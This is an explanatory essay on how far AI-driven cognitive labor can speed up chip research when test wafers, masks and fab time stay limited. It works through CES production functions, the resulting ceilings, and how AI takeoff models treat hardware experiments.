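# Cognitive labor and physical experiments in chip research: how far automation can speed up hardware progress

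## Why chip research needs both thinking and physical experiments

Semiconductor research and development aims to make computer chips faster, cheaper or more energy-efficient. It needs both cognitive labor and physical experiments. Cognitive labor is the thinking done by people or AI systems, such as designing circuits, writing code, analyzing measurements and choosing what to try next. Experiments require test wafers (thin discs of silicon on which a factory builds chips), masks that carry the circuit patterns, tools that process and measure the wafers, and time in the factory, or fab. The distinction matters for forecasts of AI progress because AI may take over the thinking well before anyone finds a way to make the experiments cheap. In that case, how far automation can speed up hardware progress depends on how much research gains from extra thinking with roughly the same supply of experiments.

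### From a proposed transistor to a product

A change that Intel made to its transistors in 2007 shows how thinking and physical experiments alternate. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow through a channel beneath it. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. Chipmakers had thinned that layer with each generation until it was 1.2 nanometers (five atoms) thick, and electrons leaked straight through it. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) describes how their team at Intel replaced it. They knew from physics to look for a "high-k" insulator, which can be thick enough to stop the leak and still let the gate's electric field through, but not which one would work in a transistor. They listed candidates, including oxides of aluminum, titanium, hafnium and zirconium, and tested them in simple capacitors, which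 gave results faster than whole transistors would have.

For two years every candidate performed poorly. Charge collected where the insulator met the gate, and the devices behaved differently each time the engineers charged them up. Both of the team's deposition methods caused this problem by leaving a slightly uneven surface, with pockets that held charge. A newer method, which lays down a film one layer of atoms at a time, largely fixed it for the hafnium and zirconium compounds. But when the engineers built transistors with these compounds, the transistors needed too much voltage to turn on, and current moved through them slowly.

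Researchers relied more on calculation at this point. Intel and other groups used simulations to trace the sluggishness to vibrations in the new insulator. The simulations also indicated that a metal gate, which holds hundreds of times more electrons than the usual silicon one, would screen out the vibrations. Experiments confirmed this. Finding suitable metals took another round of modeling, test capacitors and transistors, with many dead ends.

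Intel had its first good transistors of the new kind in mid-2003, built on a manufacturing process that was already about three years old. Development engineers then had to shrink them, put both required transistor types on one wafer, and find out how many chips per wafer would work (the yield). The company committed to the design in late 2004. Its first fully functional test chips, memory chips with more than a billion transistors each, came off the line in January 2006. Working processors followed a year later, and volume production was due before the end of 2007, about a decade after the search began. This is the engineers' own account of a success, and nobody can tell from it whether twice as many theorists would have suspected the uneven surfaces sooner. But the simulations that pointed to metal gates explained a failure already seen in test transistors.

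A later Intel project shows how much thought goes into making an experiment informative. PowerVia moves a chip's power wires from the front to the back. According to Intel's *PowerVia Test Shows Industry-Leading Performance* (2023), the company developed it separately from the new transistor it would be paired with. To isolate problems with the wiring, engineers built a test chip that combined it with proven transistors from an existing process. The chip ran at a 6 percent higher frequency. It also let them make checks that earlier chips hadn't needed. The transistors now sat in the middle of the chip, where they might overheat and where the usual methods of finding faults couldn't reach them. To check that faults could still be found, the designers planted errors without telling the validation team, and Intel reported that the team found them. Intel had planned to introduce PowerVia in 2024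 with a process called 20A, but it first reached production in a later process, 18A. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress, but still lags behind* described yields that were still low for a commercial product as the first processors approached the market.

Most improvements are far smaller than a new transistor. Making a chip takes hundreds of process steps, and nearly half of them use plasmas, electrically charged gases that deposit material or etch it away. For each plasma step, an engineer must find a recipe, a combination of pressure, power, gas flows and temperature that gives the right shape on the wafer. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) estimates that one experiment costs more than a thousand dollars for the wafer, the plasma tool and the electron microscopy. Engineers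 therefore test only about a hundred recipes out of potentially many trillions. In each round, or learning cycle, they choose a few recipes, run them, measure the results and decide what to change.

A recipe that works once still needs much more development before production. Semiconductor Engineering's *Etch Processes Push Toward Higher Selectivity, Cost Control* divides work on an etch step into three phases: choosing the tool, the gases and any helper layers; getting a uniform result across a single wafer; and repeating that result over thousands of wafers with little drift. Engineers must also show that a new recipe does not contaminate the equipment, as Semiconductor Engineering's *An Introduction To Virtual Semiconductor Process Evaluation* explains. This takes time on tools that could otherwise be making chips for sale, so experiments use up tool time as well as silicon.

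### Design, process and equipment

The examples so far come from process development, the creation of manufacturing methods. Chip design is done by different engineers, who take the manufacturing process as given. They decide on the architecture (what units the chip has and how they work together), write the logic in a specialized programming language, check by simulation and proof that the logic meets the specification, and then place the circuit blocks and route the wires between them. All of this happens on computers. Masks and wafers are needed only after tape-out, when the finished layout is sent for manufacture.

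Gottscho wrote in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development* that computers have designed chips for decades, but engineers have developed virtually all the processes for making them by trial and error. Gottscho, one of Kanarik's co-authors, worked at Lam Research, which makes etching equipment. The physics of these processes is known in outline, but the equations have too many unknown parameters and take too long to solve, and there is too little wafer data to make up for this.

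This difference affects how easily AI can do the work. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three dominant chip design software companies, now sell AI agents that operate their existing tools. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes a platform with seven specialized agents, due for general release by the end of the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026), all published speed-up figures for these products come from the vendors or their customers. When an agent proposes a piece of logic or a layout, an older, well-proven program checks it, and the agent tries again. This loop can run at computer speed, whereas a new etch recipe must ultimately be tested on a physical wafer.

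Chip design also requires some physical testing. In Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 qualified participants, checking the logic took about half of project time. Yet only 5 percent of the respondents who design custom chips reported that the first chips back from the fab worked without changes, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Siemens sells verification software and so has an interest in the subject, and the survey doesn't show why the figure fell. The results do suggest that a chip can pass every check on a computer and still fail once it is made, and each failure requires another set of wafers and often new masks.

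Equipment development is at the other end of the scale. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, compares ASML's research with chip design at a firm such as NVIDIA. A fab can often start printing a new chip design immediately, but someone must build an improved lithography machine and install it in a fab before it can print anything.

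| Field | Cognitive labor | Experimental inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Architecture, logic code, verification, placement and routing | Masks and wafers for test chips and first silicon; laboratory tests of the returned chips |
| Process development | Choice of materials and recipes, process and device simulation, analysis of measurements | Test wafers, time on deposition and etch tools, electron microscopy, contamination and reliability tests |
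| Equipment development | Design of optics, mechanics and control software; modeling of the machine | Prototype machines and parts, trial wafers, time in a fab |

Simulation counts here as cognitive labor because it uses computers and no wafers, but it often replaces experiments that used to need wafers. In an article republished by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, Lam Research claims that engineers can simulate the equivalent of thousands of wafers in days instead of months. A Lam subsidiary sells the simulator. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, go further and argue that future progress will depend on how much physical testing such "virtual evidence" can replace. In their judgment, wafer experiments, large simulation runs, measurement and long qualification cycles now dominate the schedules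 and budgets of the most advanced processes. They are arguing for where the field should go, and they don't measure how far it has got. Building a simulator also takes data from real wafers. Kanarik and colleagues had to calibrate their simulator of an etch step on existing data and adjust it repeatedly until it reproduced the trends in real experiments.

### The chip technology feedback loop

Automating this research matters for more than cheaper electronics, because AI runs on chips. Forethought describes a chip technology feedback loop in which AI systems take over the cognitive work in the research departments of NVIDIA, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies. That work produces chips that can each do more computation, which lets developers train more capable AI systems and run more copies of them. Those systems then do more and better cognitive work in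 chip research, leading to further improvements. Forethought separates this loop from two others, one in which AI improves its own software and one in which robots build more chip factories. The chip technology loop can produce better chips without adding factories. Each cycle still takes many months, because factories have to adopt the new technology and then make a stock of new chips.

Parts of the loop already exist in chip design. OpenAI says that its models sped up parts of the work on Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models. It developed the chip with the chip company Broadcom in nine months from initial design to tape-out. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives one and a half to two years as typical for such a chip, but notes that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one project to the next. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026),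 who write for a semiconductor newsletter, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members. The reused logic and the different starting points complicate the comparison with ordinary practice, and it is not known how much of the time saved came from AI.

Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes a more extreme case. Architect Labs says that two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip and that AI did nearly everything else, including the logic and its verification, in under two weeks. But Redwood has not reached tape-out, so it has not been tested as a manufactured chip. It runs on a reprogrammable chip, and the company's claim of a large efficiency gain over an NVIDIA product is based on a projection of how Redwood would perform if a fab made it.

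Forethought's own account of the loop has the same gap. It calls chip technology "virtual according to our definition", because the definition covers only cognitive research and design work. A few lines later it observes that "hardware R&D experiments must be done in the physical world". The two statements are compatible, but the loop still needs the experiments. Forethought mentions them mainly to explain why AI will master this work later than software, because it is harder to give an AI automatic feedback on how well it has done the task. It also grants that chip research would respond less to a rise in cognitive inputs alone than to a rise in all inputs together, but estimating how much less requires some economics.

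### Idea production functions, complements and substitutes

Economists who study research use an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of technical progress to research inputs and the current level of technology. The current level matters because past discoveries can make new ones easier, by supplying better tools, or harder, by using up the simple ideas.

Suppose a baker wants to invent a better loaf and has one oven. Her inputs are thinking (reading, planning, tasting critically) and test bakes. A crowd of clever friends then offers to think for her for free, but the oven still holds the same number of loaves. The friends will help by talking her out of hopeless trials and helping her learn more from each loaf she bakes. How much they can help as the crowd grows without limit depends on how well thinking can substitute for baking.

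If the friends can learn to predict how a dough will turn out, thinking and baking are good substitutes. More thought can then make up for the missing bakes, so having only one oven doesn't limit the pace of improvement. If they can't, because flour and yeast keep behaving unpredictably, the two inputs are complements. Each additional friend then adds less than the one before, and the pace levels off at a maximum that only a second oven could raise. Knowing that the inputs are complements isn't enough to tell whether that maximum is, for example, twice the baker's original pace or fifty times it.

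"Complements" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, where two things are complements if they go well together or if a job needs both. A job can need both inputs and still have no such maximum. The baker may need an oven to bake anything, yet with one oven she may keep getting faster as more friends help. Economists often assume this intermediate case, in which a given percentage increase in one input always brings the same percentage gain in output. The fact that chip research needs wafers therefore doesn't prove that wafers cap its speed. For a cap, extra thinking must also become steadily less useful as it outgrows the supply of experiments.

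AI systems can add cognitive labor to chip research, but experiments are still limited by the supply of test wafers, masks and tool time. If cognitive labor became nearly free and wafers did not, how much faster would chips improve, and would that be fast enough for each generation of chips to help produce the next one sooner?

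## The formula for combining the two inputs, and the ceiling it implies

Economists approach this question with two equations. The first is the idea production function, and the second, placed inside it, gives the amount of research that a particular mix of thinking and experiments produces. The second equation implies a ceiling on how much additional thinking can speed up research. That ceiling depends on only two numbers: the share of research spending that goes to thinking, and how easily thinking can replace experiments.

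### From research input to better chips

Let H stand for chip quality, meaning performance per dollar, and F for research input, a single number that combines everything the researchers put in. The idea production function is

dH/dt = θ·F^λ·H^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which chip quality rises, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The growth economist Chad Jones introduced an equation of this form in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Economists have since used it for particular technologies, including computing hardware, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

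The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the research input doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why research differs from manufacturing. A company that doubles all its inputs can always make twice as many goods, but a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing. An extra research team therefore helps only if it does something useful that the existing teams aren't already doing. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier estimates) that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

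The exponent β (beta) describes how ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by H gives the percentage growth rate, θ·F^λ·H^(−β). When β is positive and research input stays the same, growth slows as chips get better. Each doubling of chip quality takes 2^β times as long as the one before, or twice as long if β = 1. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites evidence of such a slowdown for Moore's law, the trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling at regular intervals. Keeping the doublings steady then requires a growing research effort.

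The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the ratio of the two exponents. Chip quality grows at a steady percentage rate only when growth in F^λ exactly offsets the decline in H^(−β), which happens when H grows r times as fast as F. With r = 2, for example, research input that grows by 5 percent a year supports growth of about 10 percent a year in chip quality.

These exponents are hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues found that a measure of research input often explains the history of a technology no better than assuming that research input has no effect. One possible reason is that the measure is incomplete, as when a count of researchers misses improvements in scientific equipment. For chip research, F has to include the wafers and tools as well as the people.

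### Combining thinking and experiments

The CES function does this with a weight and an exponent:

F = [s·C^ρ + (1−s)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is cognitive labor and E is experimental inputs, both measured as multiples of today's amount. C = 10 means ten times as much thinking as today, and E = 1 means today's supply of test wafers, masks and tool time. The weight s is the cognitive share, the fraction of research spending that goes to cognitive labor at the start. When C and E are both 1, the bracket equals s + (1−s) = 1, so F also starts at 1 and measures research input as a multiple of today's.

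The formula is a weighted average, and the substitution parameter ρ (rho) determines which kind. It is the arithmetic average when ρ = 1, approaches the geometric average as ρ approaches zero, and is the harmonic average when ρ = −1. Benjamin Jones illustrates the difference with two equally weighted inputs that both start at 1. If one grows without limit while the other stays at 1, the geometric average also grows without limit, but the unchanged input keeps the harmonic average below 2.

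Economists usually describe the same property with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how strongly a laboratory's mix of inputs responds to their relative price. Suppose the price of thinking halves relative to the price of wafers. A laboratory that minimizes its costs will multiply its ratio of thinking to wafers by 2^σ. With σ = 2 it uses four times as much thinking per wafer, with σ = 1 twice as much, and with σ = 0.5 only about 1.4 times as much. In the last case, the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on thinking, because the relative price of thinking falls by a larger factor than its use per wafer rises.

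When σ is above one, ρ lies between 0 and 1 and F grows without limit as C grows. The formula gives a positive research input even when E = 0, so research could progress through thinking alone. For chips, this would mean perfecting a manufacturing process without running any wafers. That is hard to believe for the field as a whole, though some individual tasks may come close.

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = C^s·E^(1−s). This is the intermediate case, where the baker needs her oven but can keep getting faster with only one. One percent more thinking always adds about s percent to research input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this function for technological research in general and sets s, the cognitive share, at 0.7, based on American data on the labor share of R&D spending. At that value, a million times as much thinking would produce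 about 16,000 times as much research input from the same laboratories.

With σ below one, ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and F has a ceiling. In the extreme case, σ = 0, ρ goes to minus infinity and F equals the smaller of C and E. Extra thinking is then useless from the start, because each unit of it needs a fixed quantity of experiments.

### Deriving the ceiling

Hold experiments at today's level, E = 1. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the formula becomes

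F = [s·C^ρ + (1−s)]^(1/ρ)

Now let ρ be negative, for example −0.4. C^(−0.4) is the same as 1/C^0.4, so it shrinks toward zero as cognitive labor grows. The bracket started at 1 and falls toward 1−s, the share of spending on experiments. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, is also negative (here −2.5), so a smaller bracket gives a larger F. In the limit,

ceiling = (1−s)^(1/ρ)

With s = 0.6 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.4^(−2.5), so unlimited cognitive labor would raise research input to about 9.9 times today's level.

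The table gives the ceiling for other values. Its figures and the worked examples that follow are original calculations from the formula, not estimates for real chip research. The main illustrative value, s = 0.6, is somewhat below the labor share of about two-thirds that Benjamin Jones takes from American and OECD R&D statistics. It is lower because part of a chip company's research payroll goes to people who run tools and handle wafers, and their pay belongs with experiments.

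| Substitution parameter ρ | Elasticity σ | Ceiling with s = 0.5 | Ceiling with s = 0.6 | Ceiling with s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 16 | 39 | 123 |
| −0.4 | about 0.71 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 20 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| minus infinity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row for σ = 0.5 can be read as a project with 60 days of thinking followed by 40 days of experiments. If the thinking takes no time, the project still takes 40 days, so it runs 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a system when only some of its parts get faster. Benjamin Jones points out that it is a harmonic average, the case ρ = −1. With a higher σ, researchers can also use the extra thought to get by with fewer experiments, which shortens the project further.

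Small differences in σ have a large effect on the ceiling. With s = 0.6, the ceiling is 2.5 at σ = 0.5, 9.9 at σ = 0.71, 39 at σ = 0.8, and over 9,000 at σ = 0.91. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports elasticities between tasks of 0.5 to 0.67 in calibrated models of AI-driven growth. If those values also held between cognitive labor and physical experiments, which nobody has shown, the ceiling with s = 0.6 would be between 2.5 and about 6.

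The formula matches published limits on progress in AI software. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers how fast AI algorithms could improve if the supply of AI researchers became unlimited but the computing power for their experiments stayed fixed. Computing power has the role that wafers have in chip research. With equal weights on the two inputs and ρ = −0.4, a value from an estimate for American factories, Forethought gets a maximum speed of six times today's. The formula above gives 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7, which rounds to the same figure, and it reproduces Forethought's other limits, from 2 at ρ = −1 to 1,024 at ρ = −0.1. Forethought finds a limit as low as six implausible, mainly because abundant thinking could make experiments more informative.

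The match confirms the algebra, but the sixfold figure can't be applied directly to chips, because a field gains more from free thinking if thinking now takes up a larger share of its budget. With the same elasticity, a field that spends 60 percent of its budget on thinking has a ceiling of 9.9.

### The path to the ceiling

An unlimited supply of cognitive labor is a useful limiting case, but real increases are finite. Suppose cognitive labor increases tenfold, with s = 0.6 and ρ = −0.4. Ten to the power −0.4 is 0.40, which multiplied by 0.6 gives 0.24. Adding 0.4 for experiments gives 0.64, and raising that to the power −2.5 gives a 3.1-fold increase in the combined input. Under Cobb-Douglas with the same share, the increase is 10^0.6, or 4.0-fold.

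| Cognitive labor C | Research input F, with ρ = −0.4 | Research input F, Cobb-Douglas | Responsiveness η, with ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 63 | 0.09 |
| unlimited | 9.9 | unlimited | 0 |

With ten times today's cognitive labor, the two assumptions still give fairly similar results. With a hundred times, research input is almost three times as high under Cobb-Douglas as under the assumption with a ceiling, and with a thousand times it is eight times as high. Research input also approaches the ceiling of 9.9 slowly, getting halfway there with about 48 times today's cognitive labor and 90 percent of the way with about 7,200 times.

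A higher ceiling also takes far more thinking to approach. With ρ = −0.25 the ceiling is 39, but a hundred times as much thinking brings research input to only 8.3, and reaching half the ceiling takes nearly 4,000 times as much. With ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2.5, and reaching half of it takes only one and a half times today's thinking. Two people who disagree about whether the ceiling is 39 or 9.9 would therefore disagree much less about the effect of automation over the next few years than about its eventual effect.

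Forethought makes a similar point about AI software. It argues that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give much the same results until cognitive labor has grown about 100,000-fold. Under its formula, however, the results diverge earlier. With equal weights, a 1,000-fold increase in cognitive labor raises progress 32-fold at ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) but only about 10-fold at ρ = −0.2. A 10-fold increase raises progress 3.2-fold and 2.8-fold respectively, so the claim holds for the very early stages.

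### How the value of extra thinking declines

The last column of the table shows the responsiveness η (eta), the percentage by which research input rises when cognitive labor rises by one percent. To derive it, take the logarithm of the formula with E = 1:

ln F = (1/ρ)·ln(s·C^ρ + 1−s)

A small percentage change in a quantity is the same as a small change in its logarithm, so η is the derivative of ln F with respect to ln C. The derivative of C^ρ with respect to ln C is ρ·C^ρ, and this ρ cancels the 1/ρ in front. What remains is

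η = s·C^ρ/(s·C^ρ + 1−s)

C starts at 1, so η starts at s. If ρ is negative, C^ρ shrinks as cognitive labor grows, and η falls toward zero. With s = 0.6 and ρ = −0.4, η falls from 0.6 to 0.19 at C = 100. Doubling cognitive labor from today's level would raise research input by 48 percent, but doubling it from 100 times today's level would raise it by only 13 percent. Under Cobb-Douglas, every doubling adds 52 percent.

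Experiments become more valuable at the same time. Increasing both inputs by 1% always increases research input by 1%, so the responsiveness to experiments is 1−η. It rises from 0.4 today to 0.81 at C = 100, where a small percentage increase in experiments would add about four times as much research input as the same percentage increase in cognitive labor. As η falls, each improvement in chips contributes less, through the feedback loop, to the research behind the next one.

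*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses the same expression for the share of spending that goes to one input in a competitive research sector. The expression equals a spending share because companies buy each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much to progress as the last dollar spent on any other. Benjamin Jones finds, equivalently, that a small increase in the intelligence of machines used in research speeds up progress in proportion to their share of spending, and that this share falls as they become more intelligent if tasks are complementary. If σ is below one, a chip company with abundant AI labor should therefore spend a growing share of its research budget on wafers and tools. In the example, thinking would fall from 60 percent of spending today to 19 percent at C = 100.

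### What raises or lowers the ceiling

The ceiling so far applies to research input, F. The rate of progress depends on F^λ, so duplication lowers the ceiling on that rate to (1−s)^(λ/ρ). With an illustrative λ of 0.5, a ceiling of 9.9 on research input becomes a ceiling of 3.1 on the rate of progress, and a ceiling of 39 becomes 6.3. Forethought's sixfold limit for AI software does not include this adjustment, because its formula gives the pace of progress directly.

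Both figures apply at a given level of chip quality. As chips improve and ideas get harder to find, the percentage growth rate declines if the research input is stuck at its ceiling. Benjamin Jones therefore expects a surge in AI capabilities to affect something like Moore's law more at first than in the longer run.

Trammell doubts that λ can stay constant as research input grows by large multiples. However many engineers join a robot factory to raise its productivity, he argues, it won't double within ten minutes, because they have to identify, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds. In his model, the available tools limit how much research effort people or AI systems can usefully apply at once. That would cap the rate of progress even if σ were one or higher, though the cap would rise as the tools improved.

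The ceiling rises in direct proportion to experiments. With E left in the formula, unlimited thinking brings F to [(1−s)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ), which simplifies to (1−s)^(1/ρ)·E. Doubling the supply of wafers, masks and tool time therefore doubles the ceiling, from 9.9 to 19.8 in the example. When thinking is limited, the same doubling less than doubles research input. At C = 100, it raises research input from 5.8 to 10.

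Money that a company saves on thinking could pay for some of these extra experiments. Benjamin Jones gets a higher ceiling because he assumes a fixed research budget that managers can move freely between inputs. In his example, machines account for a third of spending and ρ is −1, and infinitely productive machines raise the rate of progress 2.25-fold. With the other inputs fixed, the formula above would give 1.5. The results differ because the laboratory can spend the freed third of its budget on the scarce inputs and buy 1.5 times as much of them. In general, moving the money this way multiplies the ceiling by 1/(1−s). With s = 0.6 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling would rise from 9.9 to about 25 if chip companies could turn their entire payroll for thinking into wafers and tool time at today's prices. If they all tried this at once, prices would probably rise, at least until toolmakers and fabs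 added capacity.

The ceiling can also rise when AI takes over new kinds of work. Tadepalli derives a similar ceiling for AI research in which the scarce input is human labor, needed for the tasks that AI cannot yet do. As AI learns to do more of these tasks, the ceiling rises, even if the number of human researchers stays the same. The equivalent in chip research would be a simulator good enough to replace a test that used to need wafers. A formula with a fixed s and σ can represent such a change only indirectly, by assuming a higher σ from the start. Anyone who assumes a low σ should therefore say whether it describes today's research methods or those that abundant AI labor might develop.

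### Why the cognitive share depends on the starting point

The share s applies only to the date at which it is measured, because the spending share changes with the mix of inputs unless σ equals one. Suppose that economists repeat the exercise after cognitive labor has risen a hundredfold. They set C and E to 1 again, at the new levels, and find that cognitive labor now accounts for 19 percent of spending. With the same ρ of −0.4, they calculate a ceiling of 0.81^(−2.5), or about 1.7 times the research input of their own time. Research input has already risen 5.8-fold by then, so their ceiling is about 9.9 times the original level (5.8 times 1.7), the same as the first calculation gave.

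The calculation goes wrong only when the cognitive share and the input multiple come from different dates. If AI has already made the thinking in chip design cheaper, a cognitive share from older R&D statistics describes an earlier starting point, and part of the gain up to the ceiling has already happened.

Economists call the choice of a starting point normalization. *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth* (2025) traces it to 1989 work by de La Grandville, who wanted to compare economies that differed only in their elasticity of substitution. Here it makes the ceilings for different values of σ comparable, because all the curves with s = 0.6 pass through F = 1 at C = 1 with the same slope and differ only in how quickly they flatten. *Factor-Biased Efficiency Gains from Exporting* (2024), which applies normalization to data from Colombia, notes that it also lets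 readers interpret the weights as spending shares at the starting point. Without it, the weights would depend on the units used to measure thinking and wafers, and (1−s)^(1/ρ) would have no clear meaning.

### Why a single elasticity may not hold

The formula assumes that σ stays the same whether chip researchers have today's amount of thinking per wafer or a million times as much. Forethought considers this a serious weakness because estimates of σ often come from data in which the ratio of the two inputs varies by only about a factor of two, whereas AI forecasts extrapolate over many orders of magnitude.

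Such data can reveal little about whether a ceiling exists. With s = 0.6, doubling cognitive labor raises research input 1.48-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 1.52-fold under Cobb-Douglas, a difference of less than 3 percent that errors in measuring research could easily hide. Yet at ρ = −0.4, adding cognitive labor alone can never raise research input more than 9.9-fold, while under Cobb-Douglas there is no limit. Data on spending and prices can distinguish the two cases better than data on output can, but they too reveal σ only near the ratios of inputs that companies have used.

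The switch from steam to diesel locomotives gives a reason to expect larger changes than the formula allows. *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016), a critique of the models used in climate economics, argues that CES functions tend to preserve the original shares of the inputs. It argues that a CES function would have predicted that railways still run many steam engines today. If simulators came to replace test wafers as diesel replaced steam, a σ estimated from today's fabs would not predict the change.

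The elasticity, σ, could also fall as thinking per wafer increases. With moderately more thinking, engineers can drop hopeless experiments and learn more from each measurement. Once they have chosen every wafer as well as anyone could, further thought might add almost nothing, and σ would approach zero. *A Production Function with Variable Elasticity of Factor Substitution* (2019) presents a function in which σ rises or falls with the ratio of the inputs, with CES and Cobb-Douglas as special cases. But this function has more parameters to estimate, and nobody has observed chip research with a hundred times as much thinking per wafer.

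Forethought also cites Chad Jones's hypothesis that σ changes over time. It is low in the short run, because companies can't make good use of a sudden influx of labor with their existing equipment, and moves closer to one as they invent methods suited to the new mix. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could make this adjustment in AI research within days or weeks. Chip research would probably take longer, because new methods may require new test structures, measurement tools and calibration data, all of which depend on the same scarce wafers and fab time.

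## How simulation models of AI takeoff represent hardware experiments

Nobody has measured σ in chip research, so forecasters of AI progress must choose a value or build a model that doesn't need one. In these forecasts, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it. Simulation models estimate how long that might take by calculating AI capabilities, chips and the economy together at each time step. The most explicit of them, the Full Takeoff Model, has a separate CES function for hardware research, with physical capital as an input. Two later models leave that input out. In one, chip progress depends only on money, and the other doesn't include chip research.

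### The Full Takeoff Model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. Automating a task requires an AI system that can do it and enough chips to replace everyone who does it now.

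The forecast depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the AI software. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI system to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20 percent of them. The effective compute in a training run is software quality multiplied by computation per dollar and by dollars spent. If software becomes twice as good, chips deliver twice as much computation per dollar, and developers spend three times as much, effective compute rises twelvefold. Hardware research increases effective compute by raising computation per dollar.

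With Davidson's best-guess parameters, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and about five years if AI also helps with software research, hardware research and the production of goods. When he drew the parameters at random from ranges, the median was about three years, and 80 percent of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The drop from 12 years to five reflects all three uses of AI together, so it doesn't show how much automated hardware research contributes on its own.

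### The hardware research function

The model has three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the same inputs for all three: physical capital, human labor, effective compute, the current level of automation, and total factor productivity, a multiplier for whatever the other inputs don't explain.

These inputs enter at two levels. Labor, compute and automation determine how much cognitive work gets done, and the function then combines that work with physical capital. In simplified form, with total factor productivity left out, the hardware function is

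F = [s·T^ρ + (1−s)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the physical capital used in hardware research and T is the combined output of its cognitive tasks, both measured as multiples of their starting amounts. This is the formula from the previous section with T in place of C and K in place of E. But T is itself a CES average of many tasks, so the function has two substitution parameters. One describes how well more work on one cognitive task can make up for less work on another, and the other, ρ, describes how well cognitive work as a whole can make up for a lack of capital.

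In the model, people do every cognitive task that AI can't yet do. Once AI can do a task, developers can assign computing power to it, and the amount of work done no longer depends on the number of people available. Davidson expected AI to be cheaper than people from about that point. His full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a rough figure of $10 an hour for renting enough chips to match a human brain's computation. When AI produces more of a task than people used to, the model assumes that those people move immediately to tasks AI can't do, and that nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything.

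An idea production function then turns research input into a new level of computation per dollar, and investment at that level increases the world's effective compute. Developers use this compute for larger training runs, which let AI do more tasks, and to run more AI systems on the tasks AI can already do. Both uses raise T in the next time step. Production of goods and services pays for new capital, which raises K.

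### Unautomated tasks and physical capital

In this model, physical capital and cognitive tasks that AI can't do yet can both hold back hardware research. Once AI can do every cognitive task, only physical capital can still hold it back.

Suppose AI can do a share f of the cognitive tasks in chip research, in unlimited amounts and at no cost. The human researchers all move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1−f) times as many people. If the substitution parameter between tasks is −1, T is a harmonic average. The automated tasks then no longer limit T, which can rise to at most 1/(1−f)² times its starting level. For example, with half the tasks automated, twice as many people work on each remaining task, and T rises fourfold.

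The table shows the hardware function evaluated at these values of T. Its figures are original calculations with a fixed amount of capital. They use the previous section's illustrative values, s = 0.6 and ρ = −0.4, not Davidson's parameters.

| Share of cognitive tasks automated | Largest possible cognitive output T | Largest possible research input F |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50 percent | 4 | 2.1 |
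| 90 percent | 100 | 5.8 |
| 99 percent | 10,000 | 9.0 |
| 100 percent | unlimited | 9.9 |

When 50 percent of tasks are automated, the unautomated tasks are the main obstacle. Removing them would raise the possible research input from 2.1 to 9.9 without additional tools or wafers. At 99 percent automation, they hardly matter. Going from 90 to 99 percent raises the possible cognitive output a hundredfold but research input by only about half, because capital is then the scarce input.

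If AI speeds up chip research only slightly, the cause could be unautomated tasks or limited capital, and a forecaster can't tell which from the speed alone. Better AI will remove the first obstacle, but it will help with the second only to the extent that it can replace physical work or pay for more of it.

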